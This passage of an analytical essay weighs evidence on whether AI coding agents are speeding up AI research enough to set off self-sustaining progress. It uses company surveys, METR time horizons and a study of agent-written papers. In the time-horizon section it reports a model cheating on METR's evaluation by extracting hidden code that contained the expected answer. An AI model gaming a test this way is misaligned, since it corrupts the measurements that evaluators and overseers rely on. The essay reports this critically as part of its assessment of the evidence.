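| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

The agents do best at watching and explaining. They fail at most tasks that involve creating or starting something, including three quarters of the coding tasks in the last row. An average across all these types could rise just because researchers delegate a different mix of tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges this.

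Agents' success rate could rise a lot just because researchers change which tasks they delegate. Suppose agents always complete 60% of routine tasks and 20% of difficult ones. If researchers give them 20 routine tasks and 80 difficult ones, they complete 12 + 16 = 28 out of 100. If researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate 65 routine tasks and 35 difficult ones, the agents complete 39 + 7 = 46, even though they haven't improved. The bias can also go the other way, because people who trust an agent more may give it harder work. Measuring how much the agents themselves improved would require testing each new model on the same tasks.

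OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pre-training researchers credited people with all the central ideas and said the models had helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, pre-training researchers said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but had only started to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training (the later stages, which shape how a model behaves) and in safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

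This is a small change in one part of the research, and the evidence for it relies on people's memory. They may forget where an idea came from, or prefer to take the credit. Still, it is among the most direct evidence available on the share of ideas that come from AI, one of the measurements Cunningham and colleagues most want from companies. Researchers at OpenAI also complained that agents lack taste in choosing research directions and produce sloppy work that people have to check. But one of them had no confidence that people would have better ideas than AI for much longer.

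OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the headcount answer implies that 60 people with agents get as much done as 100 without them, so agents make each person about 1.67 times as productive. That is far below the factor of 12 from Anthropic's polls. Both numbers are opinions, but people may think harder when asked what they would give up than when asked only for a multiple. The OpenAI staff were also thinking about a whole team's work, some of which agents don't speed up.

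### From tokens to code to experiments

Companies also publish figures on how much AI their staff use and how much code they produce. The technology writer Ramez Naam compared three figures from OpenAI's September report. Researchers used 124 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) per person as before, and engineers shipped about 7 times as many lines of code each. But experiments per researcher rose to only 1.6 times the 2025 average.

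The gain shrinks at each step towards a research result, as it did between lines of code and releases in the study by Demirer and colleagues. The number of experiments is the closest of the three measures to scientific progress, but it can understate or overstate that progress. Agents could help researchers choose better experiments without running more, or make experiments so easy to start that people run some that are hardly worth the computing power.

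Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concluded from this that coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, if each line of code is as good and compact as before 2025. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

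A simplified calculation shows how to get such a result. Suppose that coding and other work matter equally to research and can partly replace each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Eight times as much code with the same amount of other work then multiplies output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If research instead needs the two in fixed proportions, merging eight times as much code makes sense only if the other work has also grown eightfold. In either case, eight times as much useful code implies a good deal more research.

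The weak point is the assumption that the extra code is as useful as the old. When code becomes easier to produce, people also write programs that matter less, and agents may need more lines for the same job. OpenAI's engineers each write about 7 times as much code as before, nearly the same increase as at Anthropic, but its researchers run only 1.6 times as many experiments. Kwa's factor of 2 is therefore possible, but it is not a minimum, although his models suggest it is.

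Anthropic also keeps an index of how far it has automated its research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate which work Claude had led. Naam notes that Claude helped with or led more than 90% of the tasks in the company's chart, but completed none of them fully autonomously.

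Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated the index and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might come close to full automation by the end of that year. His projection assumes that the share will keep rising as the remaining tasks get harder. Like the share of code that AI writes, the index measures who does the work rather than how much faster it goes, so a company could let Claude lead a quarter of its projects without finishing any of them sooner.

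### Is the feedback strong enough?

None of these figures directly shows whether AI progress could keep accelerating by itself. A threshold from Cunningham and colleagues provides a rough test. It requires research productivity to rise by at least 15% for each point gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At exactly 15%, better AI offsets the growing difficulty of new discoveries, and the pace of progress stays constant.

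Their estimate of about 9% for the actual gain comes from a short calculation. If 16 extra points on the index have made researchers four times as productive, the average gain per point is the sixteenth root of 4, minus 1:

*gain per point = 4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%*

The table repeats the calculation for other values of the uplift. The last column shows how many points it takes to double a researcher's productivity.

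| Uplift over 16 points | Gain per point | Points needed to double productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.6% | 27 |
| 2 | 4.4% | 16 |
| 4 | 9.1% | 8 |
| 9.4 | 15% (the threshold) | 5 |
| 12 | 16.8% | 4.5 |

If the true uplift is 2 instead of 4, the gain per point falls to 4.4%, less than a third of what acceleration requires. An uplift of 12, the figure from Anthropic's polls in October, would be enough if researchers had gained all of it over 16 points. So whether one concludes that runaway progress has started depends on which survey one believes.

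The fourfold uplift is the weakest input. It matches the average answer, about 4, in a survey of Anthropic's technical staff about Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research objected in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that the survey mostly captured general impressions and did not correspond to any particular definition of uplift. METR has also found that surveys tend to give larger productivity gains than field experiments, though it is hard to say how much they exaggerate.

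Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress through this channel would take an uplift of roughly 40, about ten times the fourfold uplift. Redwood Research pointed out that a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, required only about 8. By October, Anthropic's staff were reporting an uplift of about 12, and METR put the overall pace at about twice the old rate. An uplift of 12 is closer to 8 than to 40, but the polls and the earlier survey may not have used the same question, and AI is not the only cause of the faster pace.

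The threshold of 15% is uncertain too, because nobody knows how quickly new discoveries are getting harder to make. The loop through AI has to make up the difference between the direct effect of past discoveries and 1. Eth and Davidson's range for r, for a fixed supply of chips, includes both 1.4 and 0.7. The difference is 0.71 if r is 1.4 and twice as much, 1.43, if r is 0.7. The threshold could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of two, even if the surveys were perfect.

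Cunningham and colleagues name two more gaps in the data that only AI companies can fill: how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the companies, and how they divide their research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI agents. With this information, economists could at least narrow the range of possible thresholds.

### Naam's objection and the signs of a stronger loop

Naam thinks the loop is much further from the threshold. He estimates that it would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If he is right, researchers' productivity, in terms of the table, doubles only every 25 to 50 points, which is an uplift of about 1.25 to 1.56 over 16 points. Naam doesn't express his result this way, but this uplift is close to the increase in experiments per researcher that he takes from OpenAI. Much of the difference between his estimate and that of Cunningham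 and colleagues could therefore come from whether one measures uplift by what people report or by what they do.

Naam also argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He reads OpenAI's figures as showing that agents in July reached an 80% success rate only on tasks that take a person about 15 minutes. METR had estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete 80% of METR's three-hour coding tasks. Naam extrapolates from this to about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which would be 16 times as long as in OpenAI's own work. He grants that the tasks differ, so the comparison is inexact. Much of the gap remains in the later OpenAI data, which show a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours.

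Naam expects AI systems to improve themselves without human help eventually. He doubts that this will lead to runaway progress without a major conceptual breakthrough, because returns on research effort diminish. But his figures come from the months up to July, and some newer evidence suggests a stronger feedback loop.

Cunningham and colleagues write that there is "ample evidence" that the return on better AI has been rising. At OpenAI, the success rate for longer tasks almost tripled between March and October. At Anthropic, self-reported uplift doubled within a few months. The doubling is weaker evidence that each improvement made a big difference to research if the models were improving quickly. If it took four months and the models were improving by 14 points a year, they gained 4.7 points, and each point made people 16% more productive, just above the threshold. If the models were improving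 twice as fast, they gained 9.3 points, and each point added only 8%.

METR saw no evidence that a shortage of algorithms, data or computing power for training and experiments would hold Anthropic back significantly in the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic also keeps getting more chips, so we can't infer from this finding whether AI researchers could keep up the pace with a fixed supply, which is the case Whitfill and Wu's contradictory estimates cover.

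Mowshowitz reads the same report as a sign that little time is left. He writes that a naive extrapolation would put fully automated AI research less than a year away, and that METR's result surprised many people, including some at METR. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Forecasters who underestimated this year's speed-up may also underestimate next year's. But the extrapolation assumes that the trend will continue through the tasks that people still do best, and OpenAI's data on ideas suggest that AI has only just begun to do those tasks.

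### Twice as fast on a growing supply of chips

A company's models can improve twice as fast as before without the acceleration being self-sustaining. A self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue even if computing power stopped growing. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up, but computing power was still growing.

Suppose a company's models gain 10 points a year, 5 from more computing power and 5 from better algorithms. If AI then makes the work on algorithms three times as productive, the models gain 5 + 15 = 20 points a year, twice the earlier pace. If the company stops adding chips and people, it loses the 5 points from computing power, and progress continues at 15 points a year at first.

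Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on the gain per point. If the gain is 9%, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, then after another 15 points AI makes research 1.09^15, or about 3.6, times as productive. But a threshold of 15% means the next discoveries are 1.15^15, or about 8.1, times as hard, so progress slows to less than 7 points a year, below even the company's original pace. With a gain of 17% per point, research would become about 10.5 times as productive, and the pace would rise from 15 to about 19 points a year with no new chips or staff.

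## Are coding agents the same kind of thing as earlier tools?

Coding agents are like earlier tools in that they take over another layer of programming, while people still choose most of the goals and judge most of the results. But agents make decisions that a compiler leaves to the programmer, they attempt many kinds of research task, and AI research makes them more capable. In one test, agents did all the engineering for two research projects, but experts firmly rejected the papers they wrote. The record of earlier tools is therefore a fair guide to the agents of 2026, but a poor guide to a system that needs no human researchers, because people did most of the research in every earlier case.

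### Five tests

The table compares agents with four earlier kinds of tool on properties that could affect how strongly a tool's gains feed back into research.

| | Compiler | Shared library | AutoML | Code completion | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a person specify the result exactly? | Yes | Yes, in each call | No, but a person sets the options and the score | No, but a person checks each suggestion | No, a rough request is enough |
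| How long does it work alone? | Seconds or minutes | Only while a program runs it | Hours or days | A moment | Minutes to days |
| How many kinds of research task does it cover? | One, translating code | A few standard calculations | One, searching for a design | One, writing code | Many, with uneven success |
| Does AI research improve the tool itself? | Hardly | Hardly | Sometimes | Yes, since it began to use language models | Yes |
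| Do more copies act as more researchers? | No | No | No, they only search more options | No, each needs a programmer | Partly |

Several of these entries are disputable, and people who see agents as one more programming tool rely mostly on the first row.

### The case for continuity

Haldar's *LLMs are compilers* describes a language model as a compiler that translates English into a high-level language. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, has made a similar comparison, according to kau.sh's *agent compilers*. Osmani's *The Factory Model* cites the software engineer Grady Booch, who sees a "third age" of software in which developers define what they intend instead of writing instructions.

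When Dash started out, some older programmers still checked the assembly code their compilers produced. Over time they came to trust the compiler and stopped looking. He expects teams to treat code written by agents the same way. People would then have four jobs: defining how the software should work, giving the system enough context, paying for enough attempts that failures don't matter, and enforcing tests, some of which would fall to a named person who is accountable for the result.

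Communications of the ACM's *How AI Raises the Bar for Developers* mainly argues that models need context. A model can easily write quicksort, a standard method for sorting a list. To make the code useful, someone has to tell the model which records to sort and by which field, where the data come from, and how to present the result. This information may be spread over many documents, or only the people who designed the system may know it. An agent that can search a company's files will find some of this information, but not the parts that nobody wrote down.

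History supports this view. As Parnas remarked, people had called each new level of language "automatic programming", and each time programmers went on working one level up. Some programmers also describe their own jobs this way. Willison (2025) quotes the developer Obie Fernandez, who finds that agents handle the mechanical part and leave him with "judgment, tradeoffs, and intent".

If people keep choosing the goals and checking the results, the limits that Brooks described still apply, and even a perfect agent can bring only a one-time gain. But the abstraction view only describes how people and agents divided the work in 2025 and 2026. It gives no reason why agents could not take over those tasks later.

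### Decisions that change the result

Compilers make decisions too. The first FORTRAN compiler, for example, decided how to use the computer's three index registers. The rules of the language allow such choices to change how fast a program runs, but not its results.

A request in English leaves many decisions to the model. Keles, in a blog essay on whether language models are compilers, gives the example of a request for a note-taking app, which an enormous number of programs would satisfy. The model has to choose how to store the notes, what to do when something goes wrong, how secure the app should be and when speed matters more than simplicity. The person who asked may not notice for a long time which choices it made. Keles thinks that having to make these choices would separate language models from compilers even if the models never made a mistake.

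Much of the work in research is filling such gaps. The instruction "Find out whether this method works" leaves open which data to use, what to compare the method with and how strong a result has to be. A researcher who had to decide all of this before handing over the task would already have done most of the thinking. An agent saves the researcher time if it makes these choices well, which no earlier tool could do.

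An agent has to choose more reliably in longer projects. Suppose a project contains 20 open choices, and a single bad one spoils the result. An agent that chooses well 90% of the time would complete the project successfully only 12% of the time. At 99% the figure is 82%, and at 99.9% it is 98%. An agent can therefore be very useful for single steps and still fail at most projects of this length.

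### Whether predictability matters

A common objection to comparing coding agents with compilers is that compilers are deterministic, meaning they always produce the same output from the same input. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) treats this as a more important difference than the level of abstraction.

Loukides (2024), in *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?*, writes that programmers can't find faults or add features safely without a layer where they can read exactly what the program does. He and a colleague call this layer a "repository of determinism". A prompt can't be that layer, because the same prompt may produce a different program next time. Even with less randomness in the model's output, the program may still change whenever someone edits the prompt or the company updates the model. Programmers therefore have to keep the generated code and work from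 that. Loukides adds that early compilers also had bugs and peculiarities, and programmers went back to the assembly code when nothing else explained a fault.

In *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, Haldar replies that engineers have always built reliable systems from unreliable parts. For example, programmers can't predict the order of steps in a program that runs several tasks at once, so they add rules to make the result correct anyway. With language models, they can write detailed specifications and test the output.

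Loukides has the better argument about maintaining software, but the dispute over determinism has little bearing on whether agents accelerate AI research. Human researchers aren't deterministic either, and two of them would write different papers on the same question. An agent that always produced the same output from the same prompt could still have poor judgement.

The effort of checking matters much more. Suppose an agent succeeds in one attempt out of four. If an automatic test can recognise success, ten attempts will include at least one success 94% of the time, using only computing power. If a researcher needs an hour to judge each attempt, each success takes four hours of checking on average, so the agent would save no time on a task that takes three hours by hand.

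### How long agents can work alone

The best-known measure of what agents can do alone is METR's time horizon, usually given for a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how long a human expert needs for a task, not how long the agent runs. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much sooner.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* outlines the method. METR times people on a collection of tasks and runs each model about eight times on every task. It then fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write such a curve is

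*chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)*

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's model o3 at around 110 minutes. It found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

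Coding agents differ from earlier tools in that they complete long tasks of many different kinds. Earlier tools could also do long tasks. In the 1957 FORTRAN test, the programmer estimated that six minutes of work by the compiler saved him about 20 hours of coding, but the compiler could only translate formulas.

Fast growth in the horizon should also be interpreted carefully, because small gains in reliability make much longer tasks possible. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. At 99.9%, it has about an even chance of completing 693. Sceptics quoted in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* object that each additional "nine" of reliability takes about ten times as much computing power. In this example, though, the additional nine also makes tasks about ten times as long possible, so task length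 grows in proportion to computing power.

Researchers have found several weaknesses in the measurements:

- All the tasks in the original collection came from software engineering or research, as METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) points out.
- Equal steps on the scale are not equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes turned out to be hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.
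- The human times are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.
- Models sometimes cheat. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

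The trend is therefore more reliable than the horizon of any single model, but it also comes from tasks that a program can score. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam extends his comparison with work inside the companies to Google, where agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark give a horizon 41 times as long. Naam's newest figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes, which he adjusted upward to account for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. The extrapolated horizon is still 33 times as long.

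Part of this gap arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers. Naam notes that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times as fast, and OpenAI's researchers presumably judge a task's length by how long they would need themselves. Accounting for this could leave a much smaller gap, a factor of three or four, which could reflect how messy real work is.

### Work without a clear score

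Agents have also spread beyond coding. From August to October 2026, they completed an estimated 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to OpenAI data reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. An architecture search could do none of these tasks. But OpenAI's researchers credited people with nearly all the central ideas behind their recent models and complained about the agents' judgement.

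METR has tried to test judgement directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR to use, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Progress on tasks with a clear score remained exponential.

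### Two unpublished research questions

The closest look at whether agents can do research is Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues' *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training or found them online. The researchers behind each paper wrote the question without hinting at a promising approach, and one or two of them later graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

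One question was about the personas that a language model can adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was about finding a method to detect when new data differ from earlier data, for AI models that make predictions from tables.

Each agent consisted of Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenClaw, a program that lets a model use tools and start helper agents. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, GPU time for experiments, its own computer and full access to the web. The research team stepped in three times, to fix a software fault, to extend the original deadline by a day and to ask for a more readable version of the papers.

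| | Personas | Changes in data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults on rented GPUs and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those of the human researchers.

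The agents went wrong when they had to decide what to do next. The agent that worked on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours, mostly based on small tests with artificial data. It then spent the remaining days on a paper that argued no such detector could exist. One of the original researchers called this conclusion "a huge leap".

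Feedback made little difference. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the experts later named. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance across fifteen rounds of revision. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again, though they had plenty of time and had spent less than half of their model budget. Both papers also exceeded the page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without a full review.

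To check whether OpenClaw or Claude was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about changes in data with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's Codex. This agent found and used real data, which was an improvement. But it spent its whole budget in just over two days, ran experiments that were too small, and contributed nothing new.

Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The core team is known for doubting that runaway progress is near, and it discloses this. It could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic limits what that model does in AI research. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have contributed to the negative result. But the scores were far from borderline, and the same failures appeared with a second company's model.

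The study tests whether an agent can replace a researcher on a whole project, which is harder than assisting a researcher. Someone checking the work once a day would probably have told the agent to use better data. These results are therefore compatible with METR's finding that AI, used mostly as an assistant, has sped up Anthropic's progress.

It is less clear how much AI progress depends on open-ended research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary by members of the same team, predicts fast progress where results are easy to check, such as making existing systems more efficient, but questions whether this alone would lead to explosive progress. However, algorithmic efficiency is what the feedback loop has to improve, and it is fairly easy to measure. An agent that is bad at writing papers could still strengthen the loop considerably by finding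 thousands of small efficiency gains. It would be less likely to find something like the transformer, because someone first had to decide that such an unusual design was worth trying.

### Whether the research improves the researcher

A better image classifier doesn't help anyone design the next one. The networks that Zoph and Le's search produced could classify images but couldn't search for networks. AI research also did little to improve the compilers and libraries that its researchers used.

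GitHub Copilot ran on a language model in 2022, before agents arrived, so progress in language models was already improving a tool that AI researchers used every day. But this feedback loop was weak, because suggesting the next few lines of code speeds up only a small part of research. In the terms of Cunningham and colleagues, the link from better models to better tools had become strong, while the link from better tools to faster research was still close to zero. Agents strengthen the second link because they apply a model's general ability to many parts of research.

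### Whether more copies act as more researchers

A team of ten programmers has no use for a thousand copies of a compiler. If extra copies of an agent do let a team get more done, the consequences could be large. Hyperdimensional's essay predicts that the effective workforces of the leading AI companies will grow within a year or two from a few thousand to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands, most of them agents.

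Some researchers already use many agents at once. In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and the top tenth each used at least $23,000 worth. Nobody can read everything that $23,000 worth of agents produces in a day, so much of this work presumably goes unchecked or is checked by other agents.

Whether many copies of an agent are as useful as many researchers depends on whether the copies fail for different reasons. Suppose each copy has a 5% chance of writing an acceptable paper. If the chances are independent, 100 copies will produce at least one such paper 99% of the time. If all the copies have the same weakness, 100 of them may do no better than one. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents built on models from two companies made almost the same mistakes, which suggests a shared weakness.

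Someone also has to pick out the good paper. The AI reviewers in the study rejected nearly everything. If they could also recognise good work, a company could use their verdicts to train better agents. But neither agent wrote a good paper, so the study can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised one.

These problems mostly disappear on tasks with an automatic score, because copies can try thousands of variations and a program keeps the best. So far, adding copies has been like adding researchers on well-defined problems, while elsewhere it has been like running a larger search.

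### A small set of related cases

Even if coding agents belong in the same reference class as earlier tools, the class is weak evidence because it is so small. By Laplace's rule of succession, if something has failed to happen in n similar and independent cases, its chance of happening in the next is 1/(n + 2). None of the four kinds of earlier tool set off runaway progress, so the chance that agents will do so would be 1/6, or about 17%.

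But the four are not independent. Libraries, AutoML and code completion all rely on compilers, the same industry built all four, and each had limited effect because people still had to do the rest of the research. If they count as a single case, the rule gives 1/3. Nobody should take either number seriously as a forecast, but the estimate doubles just from counting the same facts as one case instead of four.

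The record is even less informative about full automation. The history of compilers and libraries would look the same whether or not progress accelerates by itself once AI does all of the research, because AI never did all of the research during that history. The record therefore shouldn't change how likely anyone considers either outcome.

The record of earlier programming tools is a much better guide to agents that assist people, because their situation resembles the earlier cases. If people still make most of the important decisions, we would expect steady progress.

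### Researchers as a rival class

If agents can act as researchers, past growth in the number of researchers may be a better comparison than past tools. That comparison doesn't directly imply runaway progress either. Bloom and colleagues showed that industries have added researchers for decades without progress accelerating in this way.

In the model behind Eth and Davidson's r, if the number of researchers doubles every year and r is 1.4, software eventually doubles 1.4 times a year. That pace is very fast but constant. A single large increase in the number of researchers brings a burst of progress that then slows. Progress accelerates only if the researchers' own results keep adding researchers quickly enough. Human researchers' work never had that effect, but AI researchers' work could, by letting more copies of them run on the same chips.

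An invented example shows how much a forecast depends on the choice of class. Suppose the chance of self-sustaining acceleration is 2% if agents are like earlier tools. If they are like researchers whose number grows with their own results, it is 50%, because estimates of r lie on both sides of 1. Someone who gives probability w to the second view should then forecast

*chance of acceleration = w × 50% + (1 − w) × 2%*

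New evidence changes w according to Bayes' rule. For example, if a result is twice as likely when agents are like researchers as when they are not, seeing it doubles the odds that they are like researchers. The table shows the forecasts of three people who start with different values of w.

| | w = 10% | w = 50% | w = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast at the start | 7% | 26% | 45% |
| After evidence that is twice as likely if agents are like researchers | 11% | 34% | 47% |
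| After evidence that is 20 times as likely | 35% | 48% | 50% |

Most of the published evidence is the weaker kind, because a very good tool could also multiply the amount of code or double a company's pace. People who strongly disagree can therefore read the same reports and still strongly disagree. The rejected papers are evidence against agents being like researchers. If such failures are half as likely when agents are like researchers, the probability for the person in the middle column falls from 26% to 18%.

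An experiment could produce the stronger kind of evidence by keeping the human staff fixed, doubling the number of agents and the chips they run on, and measuring whether useful discoveries also double. Even if the results showed that agents are researchers, no forecast in the table could exceed 50%, because we still wouldn't know how quickly software gets harder to improve.
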